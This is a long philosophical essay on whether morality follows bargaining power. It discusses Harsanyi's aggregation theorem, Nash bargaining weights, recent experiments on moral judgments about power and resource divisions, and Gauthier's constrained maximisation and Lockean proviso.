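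In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls argues that a conception of justice must rank people's claims by something other than their capacity to intimidate, because people accept principles of right to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning, as in trial by combat. He adds that a theory of bargaining needs a morally acceptable starting point, which no amount of information about the parties' preferences will supply.

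A convinced bargaining theorist can reply that Rawls has assumed the point in dispute. Rawls himself writes "I assume" when he says that threat advantage is no conception of justice, and the drummer example will trouble only people who already think that Luke has some claim to a quiet evening. Nearly everyone does think this, so anyone who wants to call the outcome of a bargain fair has to explain why the example doesn't show otherwise. The objection is less of a threat to Harman's attempt to explain why people have the rules they do, since Rawls allowed that game theory may correctly describe how rational and amoral egoists behave.

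### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up utilities. Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that it filled a gap, because Bentham had told people to sum everyone's good without saying why, and Mill had said little more. Harsanyi's *aggregation theorem* is about how to rank outcomes, and gambles among them, as better or worse overall for a fixed group of people.

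In Greaves's statement it has three premises. The overall ranking obeys expected utility theory, which means that one can value a gamble by averaging the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The ranking of what is better for each individual obeys expected utility theory too. And if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. The conclusion, in the form that Mongin (1994) gives it, is that overall value U is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

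U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

By the premise about what is good for everyone, two gambles that give each person the same expected utility are equally good overall. Overall value therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. Tossing a coin to choose between any two gambles averages each person's utility, and it also averages overall value. A rule that preserves averages in this way must be linear, so overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

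Suppose one policy gives Ann 10 units and Bob none, another gives Bob 10 and Ann none, and the two are equally good overall. A coin toss between the policies gives each person an expected 5, so it is exactly as good as a policy that gives both of them 5 for certain. Someone who values equality will object that the toss will leave one of them with nothing. Greaves notes that this is a principled reason to reject the premise about what is good for everyone, at least as applied to gambles whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

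Amartya Sen made a different objection. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount, economists at first acclaimed Harsanyi's theorems as a breakthrough in social ethics, but Sen later argued that they were hardly relevant to it. The woman who ranks tea halfway between water and coffee may enjoy tea only slightly more than water, and put it at the halfway point because she hates gambling. If so, adding up Harsanyi's utilities is not adding up welfare. Harsanyi answered that to sum people's utilities while refusing to call them welfare would be a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends him by arguing that words like "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, so he was entitled to give them one and could not have confused utility with some more definite quantity.

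Even if Greaves is right, the theorem does not fix the weights. Mongin's version starts from a weaker premise, that if everyone is indifferent between two options, the options are equally good overall. This allows a weight to be zero or negative. Greaves's stronger premise makes every weight positive, but Ann's could still be a million times Bob's. We could write the result as an unweighted sum by first multiplying Ann's utility numbers by a million, but that only moves the inequality into the choice of units. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* utilitarianism.

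### How a bargain produces weights

A Nash bargain also maximises a weighted sum. Suppose the best available agreements form a smooth curve, so that each value of u₁ goes with a highest possible value of u₂, and let s be the amount of u₂ that the parties must give up for a little more u₁. At the Nash solution a small move along the curve leaves the product of the gains unchanged, which requires that

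s = (u₂ − d₂)/(u₁ − d₁)

For a weighted sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ to be largest at the same point, a small move must leave the sum unchanged, which requires that s = w₁/w₂. Putting the two together, each party's weight is proportional to

1/(uᵢ − dᵢ)

or one divided by that party's gain from the agreement.

The party who gains least gets the greatest weight, and a party with a good alternative usually has little to gain. Suppose the best agreements lie on a quarter circle, from 100 for one party and nothing for the other to the reverse. If both would get nothing without a deal, each ends up with about 71, and their weights are equal. If party 1 could get 40 elsewhere, he ends up with about 81 and party 2 with about 58. Party 1 has gained 41 and party 2 has gained 58, so party 1's utility counts about 1.4 times as much. When the parties simply divide 100 units that each values equally, every division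 has the same total, so the weights stay equal and power affects only who gets what.

Nash illustrated his theory with two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the Nash solution, Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. Jack ends up with the ball, although it is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to him. With weights of 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack, the ball's weighted value is about 0.17 for Bill and 0.20 for Jack. Every other item also goes to the person for whom its weighted value is higher. With equal weights, Bill would have kept the ball, and the total gain would have been 18 instead of 17.

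Bill and Jack's options do not form a smooth curve, but Nash's proof covers them as well. He rescales the parties' utilities so that each gains 1 from the agreement with the largest product of gains. If another agreement had gains adding up to more than 2, the parties could mix in a small chance of it and get a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product. So no agreement has a larger sum of gains on that scale, which divides each party's gains by its gain from the original agreement.

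These weights differ from a utilitarian's in size, and they also result from the bargain instead of being fixed in advance and used for every choice. If the same two people negotiate about something else, they may get different weights.

Somebody outside the bargain has no weight in it. If A and B strike a deal that leaves a third person 1,000 units worse off, that person's utility does not appear in the product that A and B maximise. It can count only indirectly, if A or B happens to care about it. The formula for the weights does not produce this zero, because it gives a very large weight to anyone whose gain is very small. The formula applies only when both parties can gain, and Nash restricted his theory to such cases. When B has nothing to offer, there is no agreement, and A does what is best for A, which gives B's 100 units a weight of zero.

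A utilitarian and a bargaining theorist can therefore both recommend the largest weighted sum while disagreeing about what sets the weights. Binmore shows how easily the two approaches can be confused. Once his measures of personal worth have gradually adjusted to match the hard bargain, each person's measure is proportional to what that person gains from it. His weighted utilitarian rule divides each person's utility by that person's measure and adds the results, which gives exactly the Nash weights. People following the rule could sincerely believe that they were adding up everyone's good, even though the bargain had set the weights.

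### What equal weights need

Giving two people's utilities equal weight means nothing unless the utilities are measured in a common unit. If one multiplies all of Jack's numbers by ten, his choices among gambles stay the same, and so does the Nash bargain. But someone who maximizes the sum of Jack's and Bill's numbers will now give Jack every object, except perhaps the pen, on which the two tie. Bargaining theorists don't need a common unit to work out what the parties will agree to, but utilitarians do. So does a critic who complains that a bargain gives B's suffering too little weight, because the critic is comparing it with somebody else's.

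Many economists reject such comparisons. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Yew-Kwang Ng defends them, partly on grounds of common sense and partly with Francis Edgeworth's nineteenth-century idea of measuring happiness by counting the smallest increases a person can perceive. This method assumes that a just noticeable improvement in one person equals a just noticeable improvement in another, which is doubtful if some people notice finer differences than others. But a rough comparison is enough for many purposes, such as seeing that the weak man on the farm loses more in an evening of torment than the strong man gains.

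The philosopher John Broome has suggested that no independent unit is necessary, because the quantity of each person's good gets its meaning from the requirement that everyone's good should add up to the general good. Equal weights are then true by definition. Jake Nebel doubts this and prefers to think that there is an independent way of comparing people. There is good reason to agree with Nebel. If slaveholders' ranking of outcomes satisfied Harsanyi's premises but gave a slave's pain a thousandth of the weight of their own, Broome's method would imply that the slave's pain was a thousand times smaller than their own. To say that they had undervalued it, one needs either some other measure of the pain or some other reason to think their ranking was wrong.

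A common unit does not by itself make the weights equal. One can agree that B loses 100 units and A gains 1, and still give B's units a weight of zero. Greaves cites versions of Harsanyi's theorem that make the weights equal by adding an axiom of *anonymity*, under which the overall ranking does not depend on which person has which level of welfare. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* also notes that an assumption of equality is easy to add, though Harsanyi thought he did not need one, since he also argued from what people would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone. But a bargaining theorist will not accept the axiom, because on his view it matters a great deal whether the person who loses 100 units can do anything about it.

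## Experiments on whether moral judgment follows bargaining power

On the bargaining view, it matters morally whether a person who stands to lose can do anything about it. Harman had only indirect evidence that ordinary people judge this way, namely that they take the duty not to harm more seriously than the duty to help. Psychologists have recently begun to test whether they do. An experimenter can describe one situation, vary only which of two people makes a demand, and see whether readers judge the stronger and the weaker person differently.

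### Who should go down the well

*Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* (Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2025) reports five experiments with 3,025 American participants. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. The experiments used stories like this one. Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well, and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get them back, one man has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has less bargaining power because he loses more if they cannot agree on who goes.

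The first four experiments used the same seven stories. In each, two men both gain if one of them does something unpleasant. In six stories, one man has more at stake. In the seventh, two men share a taxi, and one of them has a faster train as his alternative. The fifth experiment used five new stories in which one man has a better alternative than the other. For instance, Brian and George need to meet to close a deal. If the deal fell through, Brian could make a similar one with somebody else, but George's company would be at risk.

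Some participants judged how appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to do the unpleasant task. Others read that he flatly refused to do it himself, so the other man had to. Both groups answered on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate), with 50 as neutral. In the later experiments they also rated how good, right and praiseworthy the act was, and how good a person the man seemed. The effect size *d* in the table is the difference between the two averages divided by the ratings' standard deviation.

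| What participants judged | Source of the power | Stronger man | Weaker man | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the other to do it | Mostly stakes | 60.3 | 42.1 | 0.67 |
| Refusing to do it | Mostly stakes | 53.2 | 32.2 | 0.81 |
| Refusing, average of five ratings | Mostly stakes | 46.4 | 31.4 | 0.73 |
| Asking, average of five ratings | Alternatives | 54.5 | 51.9 | 0.13 |
| Refusing, average of five ratings | Alternatives | 40.9 | 31.9 | 0.44 |

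Participants always judged the weaker man more harshly, though only slightly when he just asked and the men differed in their alternatives. They rated the stronger man's refusal close to neutral in the first set of stories and below neutral in the second. People seem to tolerate a refusal from someone in a position to walk away, but disapprove if the person isn't.

The largest gap came from a story about two colleagues, Matt and Daniel. If a deal goes through, Matt will get a $100,000 bonus and Daniel will get nothing extra. One of them has to rush to the airport for the client's signature. Participants gave Daniel's refusal 68.8 and Matt's 20.6. But many people would think the man getting $100,000 should make the trip, without considering who could hold out longer.

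Le Pargneux and Cushman expected people to judge the weaker man's refusal more harshly the more he had at stake. In one experiment, they varied Matt's bonus between $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and what Frank had dropped between a bracelet, a gold chain and his wedding ring. The stakes made almost no difference, with average ratings across all the stories of 32.8, 30.8 and 31.3. This is limited evidence against a bargaining account, because once people think Matt should do the whole unpleasant task of going to the airport, a bigger bonus cannot increase his share. But the result fits equally well with the simpler rule that whoever has more to gain should do the work.

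Le Pargneux and Cushman accept that many participants may have followed that rule. They suggest the rule could be a quick way to approximate a bargain, since the person with more to gain from a deal is usually in the weaker position. They also grant that it might be a principle nobody could reasonably reject, in which case Scanlon's contractualism would explain the results without giving power any moral weight. A utilitarian explanation is also possible, since if the man who gains more ends up better off, an unpleasant hour may reduce his welfare less. They think this unlikely, partly because people's judgments of fairness in economic games also shift when a player's power comes only from his role, such as being the one who makes the offer.

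### Splitting money and giving it away

Money can be divided in any proportion, so it allows a sharper test. Under the Nash solution, someone who could get 40 units elsewhere receives 70 when he and another person divide 100. Now suppose a donor is giving two people 100 units, and one already has 40 that he will keep whatever happens. A donor who wants them to end up equal will give him 30 and the other person 70. Having the 40 units raises his share above half under the Nash solution but lowers it below half when the donor wants equality.

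Moral judgments reverse in a similar way. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked people with no stake in the outcome what the morally best split of a fixed sum was. In one study, two parties negotiated on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. In another, they could trade with a third party. In both studies, judgments overwhelmingly favoured the party with the advantage, and standard bargaining models predicted them precisely. When the money came as a donation, people favoured equality or the party who was worse off. A preprint of the paper, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports 887 participants.

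The preprint *Hard bargains and even splits* extends the finding to 6,304 people in nine countries. As before, participants thought it fair to favour the advantaged party when the split required agreement, whether between the two parties or with a third. Their judgments again reversed when one person gave the money away. The pattern is therefore much less likely to be peculiar to Americans who answer surveys online.

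These studies are better evidence for a bargaining account than the stories about wells and airports. Nobody in them has a task to do, so the rule that the main beneficiary should do the work does not apply. A utilitarian also has no obvious reason to give 70 units to the person who could have had 40 elsewhere, since that person gives up the 40 by accepting, and an even split would be enough to keep them from walking away. The judgments fit Binmore's prediction that people will come to see the outcome of a hard bargain as fair, but they are not evidence that a sense of fairness formed in families gradually changed to match such outcomes.

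The donation results count against any claim that *all* moral judgment follows bargaining power. When neither recipient can use what they have to get more from the donor, people think the poorer one should get more. A bargaining theorist could say that norms of giving came out of some wider bargain, perhaps one that insures everybody against poverty. That may be true, but the theorist would need other evidence for it.

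### Bargaining in the head

Hardly anyone calculates a Nash solution when making a moral judgment. *Resource Rational Contractualism*, by the psychologist Sydney Levine and three colleagues, offers an account of how people could still arrive at something close to one. Ideally, everybody affected by a decision would negotiate over it. This would take far too long, so people use shortcuts. These are "resource-rational" in the theory because they save time and mental effort but lose some accuracy.

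Some shortcuts replace the negotiation. A woman who wants to take a granola bar from a colleague's desk can imagine what the colleague would say if asked, or rely on what they agreed last time. Other shortcuts set terms that cover many cases at once. Instead of discussing every week who will collect the children from gymnastics, parents can settle on a rule that one of them does it on Wednesdays. People can also agree on how much weight to give one another's welfare and then do whatever produces the largest weighted sum. On this theory, following rules and adding up welfare are both substitutes for bargaining that take less effort.

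Many psychologists have thought instead that moral rules are shortcuts to the greatest total welfare. Levine and her colleagues compare the two ideas using an example in which two people divide 10 tokens. The first person can cash in each token for $1, and the second for $2. Giving all 10 to the second person produces the most value, $20, but the first would never agree to it. The Nash solution is 5 tokens each, worth $15 in total, which most people would probably call fair. The example is evidence against maximizing total value, but someone who simply liked equal shares, and had never thought about bargaining, would also choose 5 each.

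The theory explains judgments about promises better. Most people think that the promisee has to agree before a promise is broken, even when somebody else would gain slightly more than the promisee would lose. If a promise were only a means to the greatest total welfare, people should think it fine to break it in such a case without that agreement. The theory also explains why a teacher might give his pupils' welfare great weight during the school day and much less when he visits his parents over the holidays, since he took on responsibility for the pupils only at work.

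The bargaining theory's proposers do not apply it to all of morality. They think that evolution explains parents' sense of duty to their own children better than any agreement does. Their theory also predicts that people will approve when a worker accepts terrible pay and conditions because he has no better option, since both sides gain, but they admit that many people think such a deal is wrong. Some concern for outsiders could be a habit carried over from ordinary dealings, as when a shopkeeper is as polite to a tourist he will never see again as he is to his regular customers. People may also be kind to those who cannot repay them in order to impress those who can.

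### The neighbour's blue house

In this theory, *virtual bargaining* means imagining what the other party would agree to. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested it in *When rules are over-ruled*, using a story in which a rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the neighbour's house blue. Hank has to decide without asking the neighbour. The 360 participants judged whether each of ten kinds of interference, from painting the mailbox to demolishing the house, would be morally acceptable. Each group of 60 read about a different offer, from $100 to $1 million, except one group that read about a threat to kill Hank's son instead.

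Another 100 people said how much the stranger would have to pay a homeowner to accept each kind of damage. Their answers varied widely, so the researchers set the neighbour's price high enough to cover 90 per cent of them, on the assumption that Hank should be fairly sure his neighbour would accept. If people imagine a bargain, they should be more likely to approve when the offer is large and the neighbour's price is low, and the results fit this prediction. In a regression on the log odds of approval, the coefficient was 0.136 for the logarithm of the offer and −0.212 for the logarithm of the neighbour's price, and both effects were unlikely to be due to chance.

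A utilitarian would also expect both effects, because a large payment for a little damage increases total welfare. The researchers therefore asked how much of the money Hank should hand over. Someone who cares only about total welfare might let Hank keep it all, or want an even split because an extra dollar matters less to a richer man. Someone who imagines a negotiation might want Hank to pay for the damage, or to pay half of what he received, since the neighbour could have insisted on half. Levine and colleagues conclude that virtual bargaining explains the judgments better than rules or outcomes alone.

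But 59.7 per cent of the participants rejected every proposal they saw. These people behaved as though following a strict rule against interfering with other people's property, so the evidence for imagined bargaining comes from a minority. Levine and colleagues claim only that people sometimes decide by imagining a bargain.

The experiment also assumes a rule that protects the neighbour. He can demand a share of a million dollars because Hank needs his permission, even though Hank could paint the house while he is away and keep the money. Without that rule, the neighbour's imagined refusal would give him no bargaining power. Virtual bargaining may explain how people make exceptions to property rights, but in this experiment it presupposes those rights.

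### Objections to the theory

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published the theory, printed 27 commentaries on it in 2026. The most direct evidence against the theory comes from Malter and Metcalfe's *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*. They described two situations, each with a Nash bargaining outcome, and asked people whether the outcome was moral. More than 80 per cent called it immoral in one situation, and "immoral" was the most common answer in the other. They tested only two situations, and the studies of divided money found the opposite. Still, people evidently do not approve of a result just because rational bargainers would reach it, and the theory needs to explain when they will.

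Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine and her colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgments their theory has trouble explaining, such as those about animals and people who do not exist yet. A habit of politeness toward customers can easily extend to a tourist, who is also a customer. It is much less clear which earlier bargain someone could be extending when she objects to cruelty to a calf or worries about poisoned water two hundred years from now.

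In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar object that Levine and her colleagues conflate contractarianism and contractualism. They have a point, because Levine and her colleagues use "contractualism" for both, but their main illustration, the Nash solution, belongs to the contractarianism of Hobbes and Gauthier. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar think that any account of how people judge unequal dealings needs standards of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. If they are right, the bargain people imagine may already include moral standards, and its success in predicting their judgments would not show that self-interest produced their morality.

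Another objection, which Stanford and Poulin make in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, is that people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside, not as terms they could renegotiate. A defender can reply that a rule learned in childhood may feel imposed even if it began as a compromise, much as grammar does. But the defender still has to explain why people are so relaxed about changing parking rules and so unwilling to think of slavery in the same way.

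Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out in *What is Morality for?* that other moral theories can also be combined with resource-rational shortcuts. A mind that aimed at the greatest good would need rules and habits to save time, so such shortcuts are not evidence that they approximate a bargain. In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and her co-authors welcome the commentaries for clarifying the theory's limits and use them to revise the theory.

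### From how people judge to what is right

Even if later experiments confirm all of this and show that people everywhere are more lenient towards the party who can walk away, a utilitarian could accept every result, because explaining why people make a judgment doesn't show that it is correct. Psychologists could likewise explain why many people think heads is due after five tails without learning anything about the odds. The utilitarian might even welcome the finding as a reason to distrust intuitions that favour the strong. Le Pargneux and Cushman themselves worry that such intuitions help inequality to persist, because better-off people get the same benefits for less effort.

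The experiments matter more to someone who already agrees with Harman. If morality consists in conventions people reach through tacit bargaining, then what people accept partly determines which moral claims are true, and evidence about their judgments is evidence about morality. But the experiments cannot establish that premise, because someone who rejects it will read the same data as a record of common opinion.

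The experiments on bargaining power did not include anyone like the weak man on the farm either. Frank has less power than Sam, but he can still hold the rope. Le Pargneux and Cushman did not test cases in which the unpleasant task harms the weaker party more than it benefits him, and they think it plainly wrong for a mafia boss to use his power for extortion. The person most like the weak man in any of these studies was the poorer recipient of a donation. Nobody needed his agreement, and participants thought he should get at least as much as the richer recipient.

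## Why a self-interested party would keep the bargain

A person can think a bargain fair, agree to it and still do better by breaking it. Suppose two shepherds agree to keep off each other's winter pasture, and neither can see what the other does there. They are in Binmore's prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each gains 1 by trespassing, so both trespass. Philosophers call this the *compliance problem*, and better bargaining does not solve it.

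Hobbes's character the Fool admits that people make agreements and that breaking them counts as injustice, but he asks whether injustice is sometimes rational. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, describes Hobbes's answer as political, because it relies on a sovereign strong enough to punish. Gauthier wanted a moral answer, in which people hold themselves to their agreements because they understand that doing so serves their interests.

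### Punishment and repeated dealings

A fine of more than 1 would keep the shepherds honest if every trespasser had to pay it. If the sheriff catches only one trespasser in five, the fine has to be more than 5. Paying the sheriff also reduces what the shepherds gain by cooperating.

They may not need a sheriff if they will be neighbours for many years and can see afterwards whose grass is gone. Each can keep off the other's pasture until the other trespasses, and then trespass every winter from then on. Let δ be the chance, each winter, that there will be another one. The expected number of winters, including this one, is 1/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is worth 2 each winter, while breaking it is worth 3 now and 1 in every later winter, so keeping it pays at least as well when

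2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. With a 90 per cent chance of another winter, keeping the agreement is worth 20 and breaking it 12. If one shepherd is ill and the chance falls to 30 per cent, keeping it is worth about 2.9 and breaking it about 3.4.

The bargain is harder to sustain when both men know which winter will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by trespassing in that winter, so neither can credibly promise good behaviour then as a reward for good behaviour the winter before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier winter, back to the first. Gossip discourages cheating in one-off dealings, because a shepherd who cheats a passing stranger may find that nobody in the valley will trade with him.

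Repeated dealings and sanctions probably account for most of the honesty that self-interest can explain. But they give a person no reason to keep an agreement when nobody will find out, or when the victim can do nothing about it. Gauthier thinks that someone who keeps agreements only to protect future dealings or avoid sanctions is not constraining himself, because he is still doing whatever benefits him most in the long run.

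### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

*Morals by Agreement* contrasts two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what best serves his own ends, given what he expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* keeps an agreement even when he could gain by cheating, provided the terms are nearly fair and he expects to do better by keeping them than if nobody cooperated. Both might stay off a neighbour's grass for nine winters out of ten. In the tenth, when either could gain by trespassing, only the constrained maximiser stays off, and only if he thinks his neighbour is one too. If he expects his neighbour to cheat, he trespasses as well.

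Gauthier argues that the constrained maximiser benefits from his disposition even if he does not like his neighbour, because other people can partly detect it and will cooperate only with those who seem to have it. The straightforward maximiser gets 3 when he fools someone, but he misses many chances to get 2.

Derek Parfit pointed out that an earlier version of the argument assumed people could see one another's dispositions perfectly. In the book, Gauthier assumes only that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Uzan-Milofsky calls even this a very strong assumption, and says that Gauthier explains what the skill of reading people would achieve but says little about whether people have it or how it develops. Gauthier does argue that people have good reason to improve this skill, since better judges of character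 cooperate more often and are exploited less.

### When the disposition pays

Suppose people meet in pairs at random, and let r be the share of constrained maximisers among them. Two constrained maximisers who meet have a chance p of recognising each other and cooperating. A constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one has a chance q of mistaking him for a cooperator and being exploited. In every other case, each party defects and gets 1.

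A constrained maximiser therefore starts from 1, gains 1 whenever he cooperates successfully, and loses 1 whenever someone exploits him. A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1 and gains 2 whenever he exploits someone. Their expected payoffs are

constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 2rq

The constrained maximiser does better when rp is greater than (1 − r)q + 2rq. Dividing by rq gives the condition

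p/q > 1 + 1/r

Gauthier states it for any prisoner's dilemma, on a scale where exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. If mutual cooperation is worth c and mutual defection n, the condition is

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/[r(c − n)]

The shepherds' payoffs make c two thirds and n one third, and the longer formula then reduces to the shorter one.

In Gauthier's own example, half the population are constrained maximisers. They manage to cooperate in two thirds of their meetings with one another, and they avoid exploitation in four fifths of their meetings with straightforward maximisers. So p is 2/3, q is 1/5 and p/q is about 3.3, just above the 3 that the condition requires. With the same skill at reading people, the result depends heavily on how common constrained maximisers are:

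| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | Constrained maximiser gets | Straightforward maximiser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.89 | 1.04 |

Constrained maximisation is no longer advantageous when fewer than about 43 per cent of people have the disposition. Gauthier's argument therefore explains why honesty survives where it is already common much better than it explains how honesty could start among egoists. The argument is also weakest where the temptation to exploit others is greatest. If exploiting someone were worth 10 instead of 3, and constrained maximisers made up half the population, p/q would have to be above 10 for them to benefit from their disposition.

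The formula assumes that two constrained maximisers either both recognise each other or both fail to, but one may trust the other while the other mistakes him for a cheat and exploits him. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model but still finds the argument defective. He thinks it holds only for a single actor who enters a population of people who follow fixed rules rather than making rational choices.

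Each row of the table takes the share of constrained maximisers as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, that share depends on what they choose. With Gauthier's figures, nobody would gain by changing disposition if everyone were constrained, or if everyone were straightforward. A rational person cannot tell from the argument which of these populations to expect. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier later decided that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point and that a theory of rational cooperation had to solve an *assurance game*, in which each party wants to cooperate as long as the others do.

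The model also makes it easy to shut out a cheat, because people meet in pairs and can decline to cooperate. Uzan-Milofsky doubts that this works for a road or a lighthouse, which people can use whether or not they helped pay for it. She gives the example of athletes who agree not to take steroids. A runner who suspects one rival of breaking the agreement cannot take steroids against that rival and stay clean against everyone else, so suspecting one rival may be enough to make him cheat them all. A system for excluding cheats from shared benefits might take as many resources as the system of punishment that Gauthier hoped to do without.

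It is also unclear why a rational person should want the same disposition towards everybody. A gifted liar could be honest with shrewd people and cheat trusting ones. Gauthier hopes that people read one another well enough to make this unprofitable, but his argument gives the liar less reason to be honest with those who read him badly.

### Why the bargain must not start from plunder

Constrained maximisers keep only agreements that are nearly fair, so Gauthier needs an account of where a fair bargain starts. His *Lockean proviso*, adapted from John Locke's account of property, says that nobody may improve his own situation by worsening someone else's, though he may worsen another's if he must do so to avoid worsening his own. A person's situation is worse if he has less than he would have had without any interaction with the other party.

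Pushing a man into a pond worsens his situation, but leaving a man who is already drowning does not, because he would have drowned if nobody had come by. Two castaways may each pick as much fruit as they can, since each would have had all of it if he were alone. But neither may take vegetables the other has grown, because without the other there would have been no garden.

Gauthier's main argument for the proviso is about compliance, and he illustrates it with a story about masters who free their slaves and expect them to keep serving. To add some figures, suppose a master gets 6 from a slave's forced labour after paying the guards, and the slave gets 1. If they lived apart, the master would get 2 and the slave 5. If they worked together without guards, they would have 11 to share. If they bargained from slavery, they would split the extra 4 equally, giving the master 8 and the slave 3. But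 once the guards were gone, the slave could leave and get 5. If they bargained instead from what each would have had apart, the master would get 4 and the slave 7, so the slave would have reason to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that the parties will comply afterwards only if they reached their starting position without coercion.

The master can reply that he gets 6 by keeping the guards and only 4 by accepting the proviso. As a pure maximiser, he has no reason to accept it. The slave might announce that he will refuse anything less than 7, but the master might announce that he will refuse anything less than 8, and the idea of maximising utility gives no reason to favour the slave's commitment over the master's.

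Gauthier's answer depends on how readily people comply. A *broadly compliant* person will keep any agreement that leaves him better off than if nobody cooperated, while a *narrowly compliant* person will keep only agreements that are nearly fair. Gauthier thinks only narrow compliance is rational, because people who accept bad terms invite others to impose them. This is a good reason not to reward somebody who plunders only to improve his position in later talks. But refusing bad terms has little effect on a master who gets more from plunder itself than from any fair agreement. Gauthier concedes that the weaker party should then *acquiesce* in worse terms. He also concedes that his argument assumes the parties are equally rational, and that superior technology can upset this equality.

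Gauthier's case against threats has a similar weakness. He argues that the other side can ignore a threat if carrying it out would harm the person making it. But his theory depends on people becoming disposed to act against their immediate interests. If they can become disposed to keep promises that go against those interests, they can presumably become disposed to carry out such threats too. He argues more convincingly that carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off, so rational parties would do well to commit in advance to making none. This appeals to people who expect to receive about as many threats as they make, but much less to a party who expects to make nearly all of them.

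Uzan-Milofsky concludes that Gauthier derives morality from an account of rationality that already contains it. She argues that bargainers who seek mutual advantage instead of their own have in effect been given equal bargaining power, and that the theory was supposed to derive this impartiality.

Jan Narveson, a Canadian philosopher who developed Gauthier's approach into a defence of libertarianism, replies to this charge. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that people accept morality "first because we are vulnerable to the depredations of others", and only then because cooperation benefits them. On this view, a ban on plunder is the first thing that vulnerable people would agree on, so it does not have to come from outside the bargain. Even a strong man is vulnerable when he sleeps, and he gains more from safety than he loses by leaving others alone.

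Narveson's defence bases the ban on self-interest, as the theory requires. But the ban then depends on how vulnerable the strong are. The master should free the slave if the risk of a revolt lowers his payoff by more than 2, because slavery is then worth less to him than the 4 he would get from fair terms. If the risk is smaller, he should keep the guards. Mutual vulnerability also does not explain why the parties should measure gains and losses from what each would have had without the other. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the proviso itself unattractive, partly because it lets a person do something terrible to somebody else to avoid a slight loss himself. Rational parties choosing the rules in advance could probably find better ones.

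### Agreements nobody made

Even if constrained maximisers do better on the whole, they do worse on the occasions when they could have cheated safely. Gauthier answers that a rational person should choose the most profitable disposition, and that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition it was rational to choose.

Carlsmith tests this step with an example. An eccentric named Ed offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" with enough enthusiasm. You press it and take the money home, where your roommate makes a breakthrough with her jigsaw puzzle and shouts "Eureka!" Acquiring the disposition was clearly rational, but tearing out your hair now seems to do you no good.

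Gauthier could answer that Ed paid for pressing the button and did not care whether any hair came out. A shepherd's neighbour, by contrast, keeps off the grass because he expects the shepherd to do the same, so the benefit depends on what the shepherd will do. Carlsmith accepts that this difference is important. He is happy to keep an agreement with someone who has relied on a correct prediction that he would keep it, and he does not much mind whether philosophers call this instrumentally rational.

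That defence covers agreements people have actually made, and perhaps unspoken understandings between people who have judged one another's characters. But Gauthier's moral rules are the terms people *would* have reached in an imagined bargain that none of us took part in, under conditions that many real negotiations do not meet. To get from that bargain to a reason for acting today, he seems to need something like what Carlsmith calls Principle P. According to this principle, if it would be rational in some situation to acquire a disposition to act in a certain way, then it is rational to act in that way when the occasion comes.

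Principle P is far too permissive. Suppose Ed offered to pay you to become disposed to tear out your hair when your roommate shouts, and you foolishly turned him down. Acquiring the disposition would still have been rational in that situation, so under Principle P you should tear out your hair when your roommate shouts. The same follows even if you never met Ed, because he could have made the offer to anybody. Some other eccentric could also have paid you to do the opposite, so Principle P implies that you should both tear out your hair and leave it alone.

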